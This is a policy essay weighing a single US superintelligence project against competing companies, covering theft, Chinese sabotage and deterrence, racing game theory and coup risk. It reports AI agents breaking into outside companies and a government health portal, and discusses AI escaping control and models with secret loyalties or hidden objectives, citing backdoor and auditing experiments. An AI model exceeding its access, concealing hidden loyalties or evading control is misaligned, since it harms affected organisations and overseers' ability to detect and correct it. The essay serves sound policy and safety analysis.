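The advantage of a single project may be clearest against thieves weaker than China. Hadshar and Davidson reason that better defences would stop criminals and small states, which could not respond by trying much harder. China could try much harder, so a merger is more likely to keep dangerous AI from spreading widely than to keep it from China.

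### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Soviet government heard of British and American plans for an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, according to the US Department of Energy history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. The secrecy itself was a clue to the physicist Georgii Flerov, who wrote to Stalin in April 1942 after noticing that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

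No German or Japanese spy got into the Manhattan Project, and its security officers foiled Soviet attempts to recruit scientists in Berkeley and Chicago. But the historian Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that officers at Los Alamos read letters and listened to telephone calls without catching a single spy. At least three were working there. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all chose to help the Soviet Union out of conviction, and none of them knew about the others.

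The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was almost identical in design to one the Americans had tested 49 months earlier. OSTI estimates that spying brought it forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994) relays estimates of about two years. Without spying, the American lead might have been 61 to 73 months, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Wellerstein is wary of any such figure, because the Soviets repeated the American work before relying on it. They also had to produce their own uranium and plutonium, which was most of the job.

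A copied AI model would save the thief much more work than stolen bomb designs did. The thief could run it immediately on suitable chips and confirm that it is genuine without repeating the training. A country short of chips would get less use out of a stolen model, just as a country short of uranium and plutonium got less use out of stolen bomb designs in the 1940s. The theft of a superintelligent model could therefore erase more of the American lead than Fuchs and the other spies did, especially if China had plenty of chips.

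The Americans also misjudged how much of their lead was left. Their analysts thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in 1953, nearly four years later than they actually did. A history published by the CIA attributes the error partly to a failure to allow for what the Soviets had learned from spies. If a government planned a six-month pause in AI based on a similarly mistaken estimate, it could find out halfway through that it had no lead.

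OSTI's historians think it very unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project, given how many Americans sympathised with communism and how large the Soviet network already was. Few American researchers sympathise with the Chinese government today. But Beijing can use other methods, such as putting pressure on researchers' relatives, and merging the labs would not protect against that.

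### The expected lead

A simple calculation can combine speed and theft. If a theft would wipe out the lead completely:

expected lead = lead without theft × (1 − chance of theft)

The following numbers are invented. With several companies, America has a six-month lead and a 30% chance that theft erases it, so the expected lead is 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 months. Merging them into one project extends the lead to nine months and reduces the risk to 20%, so the expected lead is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 months. On these numbers, the merger looks well worth it.

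Now suppose that China reacts. It speeds up by three months and tries harder to steal the weights, which raises the risk to 40%. The expected lead falls to (9 − 3) × 0.6 = 3.6 months, less than the companies would have had. Other reactions give other results:

| China speeds up by | 20% chance of theft | 30% chance of theft | 40% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 months | 6.3 months | 5.4 months |
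| 3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 2.1 months | 1.8 months |

One project would have a longer lead than the companies' 4.2 months in every case where China does not speed up, and a shorter one in every case where China gains six months. If China gains three months, the result depends on the risk of theft, with the two arrangements tied when that risk is 30%. On these numbers, the argument that a merger would widen the lead depends on China reacting fairly weakly.

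The comparison also depends on the assumption that theft erases the whole lead. If theft erased only a quarter of it, roughly as Soviet spying did, the expected leads would be nearly equal, at about 5.6 months for the companies and 5.4 for the merged project once China's reaction is included.

An average can mislead here too, because the United States would either lose its model weights to theft or keep them. Suppose American developers needed four months to make a new kind of AI safe. They would have that time in 70% of cases with several companies, in 80% with one project, and in 60% with one project once China had reacted. Leads of six and nine months would both be long enough, so only the risk of theft matters.

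### Hadshar and Davidson's best guess

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess, which they hold with little confidence, is that it would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. They don't expect it to make an American victory much more likely, since China would work faster and try harder to steal the weights. They think anybody who is very confident that centralizing would be good is mistaken. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the arrangements.

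They also list seven ways in which they could be wrong:

| Their best guess assumes that | It could be wrong if |
|---|---|
| The state can secure several companies well enough | Only a single project can be secure enough |
| Regulation can restrain racing between American companies | Good rules prove too hard to write or pass |
| China would speed up in reply to a merger | China lacks the chips, or the merger goes unusually smoothly |
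| Nobody has a convincing way to keep a single project in check | Somebody designs one |
| Concentrated power is the greater danger | Loss of control over AI, or its spread to dangerous groups, is worse |
| Neither arrangement is clearly better in the form America would get | A very good single project becomes possible, or only bad versions of several companies do |
| The United States can avoid centralizing | It happens anyway |

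Centralization may not be inevitable. Rising costs may drive some companies out, but two developers can both survive if total revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it. The enormous spending of 2026 has so far gone into several competing projects.

The fifth row depends heavily on a personal judgement of how likely AI is to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance below 10%. A reader who puts it at 50% could accept everything they write about China and theft and still prefer one project, if that project were more likely to pause.

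The American government can do more about China's chip supply than about any other factor in the table. If export controls keep China short of chips, it will have fewer to pool and will get less use out of a stolen model. That shortage would make a merger more likely to extend the American lead, but it would also protect the lead that separate companies already have.

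## How rivals might try to stop an American project

A government that expects to lose the race to superintelligence can work faster, steal the leader's model weights or attack its project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for an American crash programme, that superintelligence would let the United States dominate everyone else, also gives China a reason to attack it. Chinese leaders who accepted this reasoning would see the project as a threat to their country's survival, whatever American officials promised to do with the result.

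Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments act rationally, know what is at stake and put their own survival first. They take these assumptions from people who want a race and ask what else would follow from them.

### Why a rival might attack early

If a superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have to act before it existed, because afterwards they would have no credible threat left. Katzke and Futerman think China might choose a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. The attack would only have to erase the American lead. The United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a government that expected to lose its independence anyway could decide to take that risk.

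The isolated facility that Harris and Harris want would make theft less likely but an attack more likely. As long as Chinese spies can copy the project's work, China keeps pace and the United States gains little. China would have more reason to use force if its spies could no longer copy the work.

A government deciding whether to attack could compare two quantities:

benefit of attacking = chance of disaster if the project continues × share of that chance the attack removes × harm of the disaster

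cost of attacking = chance that the attack starts a nuclear war × harm of that war

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 40% chance that the American project ends in disaster for them, and that they count this disaster and a nuclear war as 100 units of harm each. A missile strike that halves the danger prevents 20 units of expected harm. If the strike has a 15% chance of starting a nuclear war, it adds 15 units and they attack, but at 25% it adds 25 and they don't. A quiet hack that removes only a tenth of the danger prevents 4 units and, with a 1% chance of war, adds 1, so it makes sense whether or not the strike does. Hacking is therefore the more likely response, even if it achieves much less.

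### Three ways out

Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three conditions under which the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war.

China might not have realised what superintelligence could do. One reply is that China then isn't racing, so the United States has no reason to race either. But Chinese companies could approach superintelligence while officials still treated AI as an industrial tool. The United States would then have a reason to hurry, and China would have no reason to attack, at least until an American crash programme alerted its officials to the technology's potential.

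The United States might hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman, like the experts whom Harris and Harris consulted, think that China would notice the project. Its progress would be easier to hide, because satellite photographs can show a data centre but not whether the model inside has just learned to design its successor. But hiding it might not help much, because a frightened government with no information about the project's progress could easily overestimate it.

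Finally, China might think its own chance of winning was good enough that it would rather race than fight. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a close race would leave nobody time for safety work, and Aschenbrenner gives that time as a reason to want a lead. This condition best matches the situation at the end of 2026, with American models roughly four to eight months ahead. A merger that greatly widened the lead could convince China that its chance was no longer good enough.

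The list isn't complete, because China could also doubt that an attack would work or that it needed one. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think preventive war is possible but give several reasons to doubt it. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

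They expect those doubts to weaken if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A race would also increase the risk of a war over Taiwan and its chip factories.

Miscalculation could also lead to war. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. One side might not know that hackers had already compromised its weapons. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared being disarmed might fire its nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

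### A weapon nobody controls

Katzke and Futerman also argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would be decisive should worry more about losing control of it, because if that belief is right, losing control is both more likely and more harmful. They take no position on how likely it is.

If a system could defeat any army in the world, no army could stop it once it escaped its developers' control.

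The risk of losing control of AI depends on how quickly its capability grows. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, and methods that kept one model under control might fail on a much more capable model a few weeks later. A race increases the risk by moving people and chips from safety research to capability research. This part of the argument is plausible but doesn't include an estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the baseline risk is 1% could agree that haste doubles it and still want to race.

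Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a developer that runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this only sped up progress tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider loss of control "highly likely" if people start such a process at full speed with today's safeguards.

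Hendrycks and colleagues compare the risk of a race for superintelligence with that of the first atomic test. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. In a race for superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a risk of 10% or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, to avoid falling behind.

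### The game

If a race is so dangerous for everyone, governments might be expected to avoid it. Katzke and Futerman use a simple game to show when they would. America and China each choose to hold back or to race, and the numbers show how well each does:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | Both get 10 | America gets 0, China gets 2 |
| America races | America gets 2, China gets 0 | Both get 1 |

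(The table printed in *The Manhattan Trap* matches its text only if the column player's payoff comes first. Read in the usual order, it gives a lone racer 0 and the restrained side 2, so nobody would ever want to race.)

In this game, each side does best by matching the other. If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only when they expect the other to race.

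Let p be the chance that China holds back. America can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better when:

10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9

America should therefore hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that China will too, even if it thinks China will probably race. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe imperfect inspections could be enough to support an agreement.

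That low threshold comes from the payoff of 2 for a lone racer. If a lone racer gets T instead, restraint is better when p exceeds 1/(11 − T):

| What a lone racer gets | Chance of restraint needed from the other side |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 5 | More than 17% |
| 8 | More than 33% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 10 | Restraint is never better |

Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Inspections alone can't solve this, because a side that knew the other was holding back would have even more reason to race.

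The game's payoffs reflect Katzke and Futerman's belief that a country racing alone would probably end up in a war, lose control of its AI or lose its own democracy. So the game does not by itself support their conclusion that governments can cooperate. Aschenbrenner believes that a lone American winner could protect the free world and then make its AI safe, which is closer to a payoff of 12. Game theory cannot settle this disagreement about the value of winning.

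An example elsewhere in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how easily the answer can change. In it, America is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its survival will build superintelligence because that is the smaller risk.

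This example leaves out the danger of an attack. If the American project also had a 15% chance of provoking a ruinous war before it was finished, the total risk would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.90), or about 24%, and holding back would be safer. Inspections could also make holding back safer if they reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20% to less than 10%.

Each government also has to guess how much the other values winning. Amodei has written about an "eternal 1991", and the Pentagon's AI office wants "decisive military superiority". A Chinese official who takes these phrases seriously could conclude that America values winning at more than 10 and will race whatever China does, so Chinese restraint would bring no benefit.

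The game treats America as one player, but several American companies are developing frontier AI. A president could promise restraint only with the power to stop all of them. A regulator that can block training runs, as Amodei proposes, would have that power, so the government could enforce restraint without running its own project.

### Checking that nobody is cheating

An agreement to hold back would need inspections, which Katzke and Futerman say are hard to arrange because an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see military secrets. Arms control works best when a weapon looks different from civilian equipment and the economy doesn't depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need the very largest data centres and nothing would depend on it yet.

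In 2024 it was easier to believe that a superintelligence project would stand out by the size of its data centres. American companies now build data centres that large for commercial models, and several of them openly hope to reach superintelligence. An inspector would have trouble telling a forbidden training run from one for the next version of a popular product. A government project on its own site would be easier to identify, which would help both inspectors and anyone choosing a target.

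### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues start from much the same premise as Katzke and Futerman but trust promises less. They think a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. They also reject the Manhattan Project that the Commission recommended to Congress. In their description, it would gather the country's AI chips in a desert compound that satellites could easily watch and missiles could easily hit, and many of its best researchers would be Chinese nationals. China, they write, "would not sit idle" while the project worked towards a monopoly on power.

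An American project could cause a crisis even if it failed. In one scenario, the project stays ahead of China and keeps control of its AI but never reaches superintelligence. The global balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. Under MAIM, no country tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because each expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

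Rivals would start covertly, using spies to find out what a project was doing, perhaps through a security flaw in its staff's phones. An insider might then corrupt training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that didn't work, an attacker could openly disable the cooling system or a nearby power station. Missile strikes on data centres would come late, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary.

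"Superintelligence Strategy" says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the relationship between the AI powers, because defending a large project is much harder than damaging it. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage it during construction.

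Hendrycks and colleagues oppose some of the security that supporters of a state project want. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable to retaliation, and Hendrycks and colleagues would like a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. They think companies should be able to keep terrorists out, but that keeping a superpower out would take years and drive away foreign researchers. If they are right, building the sealed facility in Harris and Harris's plan could provoke the attack it is meant to withstand.

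"Superintelligence Strategy" also suggests ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would agree on what each step of escalation meant, put large data centres far from cities and let inspectors confirm that ordinary commercial services were harmless. An AI system might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, so that no foreign official saw the site's secrets. The standoff is meant to give countries a reason to accept inspections, because a project open to inspectors would be less likely to be attacked. It is not meant to last for decades.

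Unlike Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues want a balance between states rather than an American victory. Whether threats of sabotage could maintain one is disputed. *Against racing to AGI*, by two of Rendall's co-authors (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), counts deterrence among the promising ways to avoid a race, but says it would slow progress without stopping it for good. Stuxnet, the malware that Hendrycks and colleagues give as an example of covert sabotage, supports that view. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich much more uranium.

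Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that deterrence could lead to a wider military conflict. If developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with a missile strike, so any dispute about a training run would involve deciding whether to start a war. This counts against Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that missiles would probably be unnecessary, because that claim depends on computer security staying poor. AI that finds and repairs software flaws could improve security a great deal.

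Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. A developer whose training run is sabotaged may blame a software fault, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because the attacker can avoid a diplomatic crisis. But attacks that a country never notices can't deter it. They answer that each side should make its readiness to sabotage well known while keeping particular attacks hidden. That might work, though every accidental failure in a data centre could then look like an attack.

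Timing an attack is also difficult, because a rival has to act after a project becomes dangerous and before it succeeds. If AI research suddenly sped up inside existing data centres, a foreign government might have only weeks to notice and respond. Nuclear deterrence allows more time, since a country can still retaliate after the first missiles land. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics whom Rendall and colleagues cite, titled their response *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

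These criticisms are stronger against the claim that MAIM is a stable system than against its warning that rivals might sabotage a project. Sabotage can hurt a project without stopping it permanently. If a merger gained two or three months from pooling chips, one spoiled training run could cancel the gain.

### Whether ownership matters to Beijing

The threat of sabotage is a reason against a government project only if the project would provoke China more than private companies with the same capabilities would. On the strictest version of the premise, it wouldn't, because a decisive weapon would be just as dangerous to China if OpenAI held it. The US government could take the weapon over or order the company to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way.

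Chinese leaders have other reasons not to rely on the distinction between private and government projects. American companies sell AI to the Pentagon, and their government helps them find customers abroad. Washington calls Chinese developers "ostensibly private", and Beijing could easily say the same about American ones. An AI that escaped from a company would also be as dangerous to China as one that escaped from a government laboratory.

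Katzke and Futerman describe Chinese strategists' idea of "asymmetric strategic stability", in which both powers remain vulnerable to each other. An American system that could find China's missiles would end that stability, whether the government or a private company owned it.

Beijing would draw conclusions about American intentions from a government project. A company that builds a powerful model probably wants to sell it, but if the US government spent hundreds of billions of dollars to reach superintelligence before China, Chinese officials would have to assume that it had a strategic purpose and meant to use the result. Companies also publish test results and release products, so foreigners can follow their progress. A secret project would leave China to imagine the worst. A government project would probably also be more capable, because it would pool the companies' chips.

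Trump administration officials now call all AI "super intelligence", which makes American intentions harder to read. A Chinese analyst can't tell from the name whether a Super Intelligence Office is trying to build superintelligence or buying ordinary AI software.

A state project could reassure China in one respect, because Beijing would have a single counterpart that could sign an agreement, open its site to inspectors and keep its promise. Under private development, American officials would first have to control several companies whose plans they may not fully know.

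China might fear a state project more than a private one but be more careful about attacking it openly. Bombing a federal laboratory would be an act of war against the United States, while breaking into a company's network is ordinary espionage, which governments rarely go to war over. Private companies would probably suffer more frequent but less serious attacks, and a state project would run a smaller risk of a much worse one.

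On balance, a state project seems more provocative than private ones, mostly because of its declared purpose, secrecy and pooled computing power, and less because of state ownership itself. Private developers would lose much of their advantage if they merged, hid their work or announced that they were building weapons to beat China. A government project would be somewhat less provocative if it published its safety results and accepted inspectors.

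Rendall and colleagues also find that China's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people associated with the United States have created nearly all of the story of a race for lasting dominance. If so, the United States could still avoid provoking such a race, unless China's private plans are different.

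China could also obstruct a project without attacking it. It supplies much of the world's rare-earth minerals, which many high-tech industries need. Its shipments remain far below their levels before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues expect that countries might threaten assets unrelated to AI, and restricting mineral exports further would be a fairly safe way to do that.

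### After the summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed to limit how capable AI becomes.

The September meeting produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council writes "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The next round was due in November, but it is unclear whether officials held it.

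In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two countries to use the talks to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

The incident channel could prevent a war started by an AI accident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack. Washington could quickly call to explain the mistake, but only if it knew about it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo points out that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. A state project would make reporting simpler,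 since the government would already know about its own incidents. But Beijing might be slower to believe that a break-in by a government's own AI was an accident.

In Shenzhen the two presidents also discussed military AI. Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would extend beyond nuclear weapons to other major military actions if both sides read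 it as Bessent does.

The understanding would limit how the countries use AI in war, but not what they build. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Nothing in the understanding would prevent an American monopoly on superintelligence, which officials in Beijing might fear. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that the relationship could support, VOA reports.

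The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A treaty limiting superintelligence looks unlikely, but Rendall and colleagues suggest a more modest kind of cooperation. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because the theft or accidental use of a Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. American companies already publish some of this research, and Chinese developers can read it the same day, whereas a secret government project would have to declassify it first.

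## How a monopoly on superintelligence could weaken liberal institutions

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project could end liberal democracy in the United States even if it survived sabotage, kept its AI under control and reached superintelligence before China. A system that could overpower a foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed.

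The argument behind this fear is about dependence:

1. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials, experts and taxpayers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.
2. Courts and legislatures have hardly any force of their own. They can restrain a ruler because enough of those people will side with the law.
3. Advanced AI could do these people's work, and it would refuse an order only if its developers had designed it to.
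4. A ruler with such AI could therefore ignore anyone who refused.
5. If one body controlled the best AI, courts, legislatures and voters would have nothing of similar strength with which to enforce limits on it.

These political dangers can arise even if AI stays under human control, and a perfectly obedient system would suit a dictator best. Carvalho (2025) complains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed such dangers.

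### The power to refuse

Rebel soldiers occupied Berlin in March 1920 and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Officials ignored his orders, the central bank would not pay him, and a general strike cut off the city's water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days, although nobody had defeated his troops.

The number of people a ruler needs makes a large difference. If an illegal order requires the help of n people, and each has an independent chance r of refusing or raising the alarm, then:

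chance that nobody refuses = (1 − r)ⁿ

With an invented r of 5%, the results are:

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 5 | 77% |

Replacing the first 50 people with AI raises the ruler's chance by about seven percentage points, and replacing the next 30 raises it by another 28. The early replacements would look harmless, and the danger would grow fastest after AI had replaced most of the people.

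In practice, refusals are not independent, because one person's refusal encourages others and a ruler can pick helpers who are unlikely to object. Many dictators have found enough willing people, so refusal has never been a dependable protection. It works best against sudden, flagrant abuses that require many people's help.

Oil-funded governments are a rough test of what happens when rulers need taxpayers less. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, though later researchers disputed whether oil was the cause. Norway was a long-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government suddenly stops depending on taxpayers. But the Norwegian government still needed Norwegians as police, soldiers and civil servants, and advanced AI could reduce that need too.

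Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on centralization, thinks AGI could weaken democracy by removing the economic need for educated and empowered citizens. According to 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, industrial countries needed such citizens to stay competitive, which allowed democracies to flourish. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were industrial dictatorships, so industry may have made democracy possible without making it likely. In that case, AGI would remove one of several supports for democracy.

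A ruler with advanced AI would still depend on other people. AI in late 2026 can replace an analyst more easily than a riot policeman, and data centres need technicians, electricity and imported chips. Like soldiers and officials, the technicians could refuse to cooperate, but there are far fewer of them, so a ruler could watch them closely and pay them well. A president who wants to clear a crowd from a square still has to send people, so the argument that AI frees rulers from needing others' cooperation becomes much stronger once robots can do physical work.

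### AI that serves a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might exploit this loss of dependence. The group could use AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, or exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

An army that replaces soldiers with AI has to decide whom the AI obeys. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. An AI has no such duty unless its developers build one in. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warned that developers could instead program it for "complete obedience". A president could present obedience as a safety measure, since few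 people want weapons that dispute orders, and an AI that refuses orders on legal grounds could indeed misjudge the law in the middle of a battle. A president would not need a whole army of obedient AI to stage a coup, because, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has a hidden tendency to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. It would behave normally in tests and daily work until its loyalty mattered. If AI helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, so a single act of tampering might eventually affect systems across the government.

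Nobody has publicly documented a secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model, but researchers have created hidden behaviour in experiments. In 2024 an Anthropic team trained models to misbehave under particular conditions and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Experts with enough access can therefore catch some hidden objectives today, but a secret project would give few outsiders that access. A superintelligent system might also be much better at concealment. Even an ambitious president has a selfish reason to want independent inspectors, because the system might be secretly loyal to someone else.

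The people who run a frontier project can also use its strongest model before anyone else. The model would do the work of a huge staff of strategists, lawyers, hackers and weapons designers, none of whom would leak to the press. A lead of a few months could be enough to outmanoeuvre a congressional committee whose AI was a generation older, even though it might not help against China's submarines.

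These dangers exist in companies too. In 2017 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged Elon Musk to avoid a structure in which he could "become a dictator if you chose to", as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recounts. But a company starts out much weaker than its government, which can monitor it and take it over by force if it becomes too powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that these constraints do not apply to a government-led project.

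### What a single project adds

In their research note, Hadshar and Davidson argue that merging the American projects would concentrate power by removing competitors, reducing everyone else's access to advanced AI and tying the merged project more closely to the government.

Rival developers have the expertise to recognise misconduct in each other's systems and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to convince customers that their AI serves the customers' interests rather than the developer's. A merged project would face neither pressure, so a secret loyalty in its AI would be harder to discover. Competition offers only partial protection, however, because rivals can test the models a company sells but can't normally inspect the ones it uses internally, where the worst abuses would be easiest to hide.

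Competition also pushes companies to sell good models soon and at low prices. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, leaving newspapers, state governments, opposition parties and ordinary citizens with much weaker tools. Competing companies hold models back too. According to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, Anthropic at first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model only with a limited group, so that they could fix weaknesses in their computer systems. But a company that holds a model back for long may lose customers to a rival, a risk that a single project would not face.

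Hadshar and Davidson expect the federal government to work closely with AI developers under any arrangement. But the president's time is limited, and five companies would each get less of it than a single merged project would. The merged project would gain access to the government's money, intelligence and armed forces, and there would no longer be independent developers that might refuse to help the government.

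Hadshar and Davidson are unsure how large the combined effect would be. A well-designed project might concentrate power only a little more than several companies would, particularly if a few companies ended up dominating anyway. But the design would consist of policies, which officials can repeal more easily than they can get rid of a competitor with its own chips, customers and lawyers. They also ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough.

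Control can also shift towards the security services without a merger. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that frontier AI creates real security risks but worries that treating it as a security matter will place it with "the intelligence community or capricious political appointees". Jay Clayton is both head of the Super Intelligence Force and director of national intelligence, which is consistent with that worry, although the Force controls no models.

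Concentration of this kind would harm the United States more than China. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that an authoritarian system "pays no domestic price" for centralizing AI, because it already concentrates power. A democracy would give up some of the pluralism it wanted to protect. That is a good reason to consider the domestic harm, but it doesn't show whether a more pluralist country would win the race.

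### Haste, secrecy and republican limits

Katzke and Futerman add that a race would shut the public out, because a project that had to beat China would work quickly and in secret. Voters would have no say in what the system was for or whom it obeyed. In their view, a superintelligence compatible with democracy would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Choosing those principles takes political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering, and a race leaves little time for it. Excluding voters also weakens the case for the race if Americans justify it by their democratic values.

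A race does not necessarily exclude the public. Congress debated Apollo's budget openly every year, even though the program was a race against the Soviet Union. A superintelligence project would require more secrecy, because a published training technique could directly help China. But voters can decide who should control a system, and what the government may use it for at home, without learning how it works.

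More fundamentally, Katzke and Futerman worry that superintelligence might be incompatible with democracy even without a race. They draw on *Bounding Power ~ ∞* (2024), an essay by the political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh. The essay belongs to republicanism, a tradition of political thought (unrelated to the American party) that aims to limit power so that nobody can rule as a despot. Many republicans consider living at the mercy of even a kind master a form of slavery. Superintelligence could create a power so great that no limits on it would be credible. The best remaining hope might then be an enlightened despot, the kind of ruler the framers of the US Constitution designed their system not to depend on.

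Deudney developed the theory behind this worry in *Bounding Power* (2007). A Carnegie Council review of the book explains its terms. Anarchy is the absence of authoritative order, hierarchy is order through subordination, and "negarchy", a word Deudney coined, is an order in which the parties restrain each other. The United States Constitution sets up a negarchy among the branches of government and the states. A single body with superintelligence would push the country towards hierarchy. Several such bodies would restore negarchy only if they could restrain one another.

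The essay's weak point is its assumption, suggested by the infinity sign in its title, that superintelligence would give its holder practically unlimited power. If it did, no constitution could contain that power. But the first superintelligence may not be decisive, and courts and legislatures would have a better chance of restraining a weaker holder.

### The nuclear precedent

The American government has held nuclear weapons since 1945, and no other country had them until 1949, yet the United States did not become a dictatorship. Anyone who expects a state monopoly on superintelligence to destroy American democracy has to explain why the nuclear monopoly didn't.

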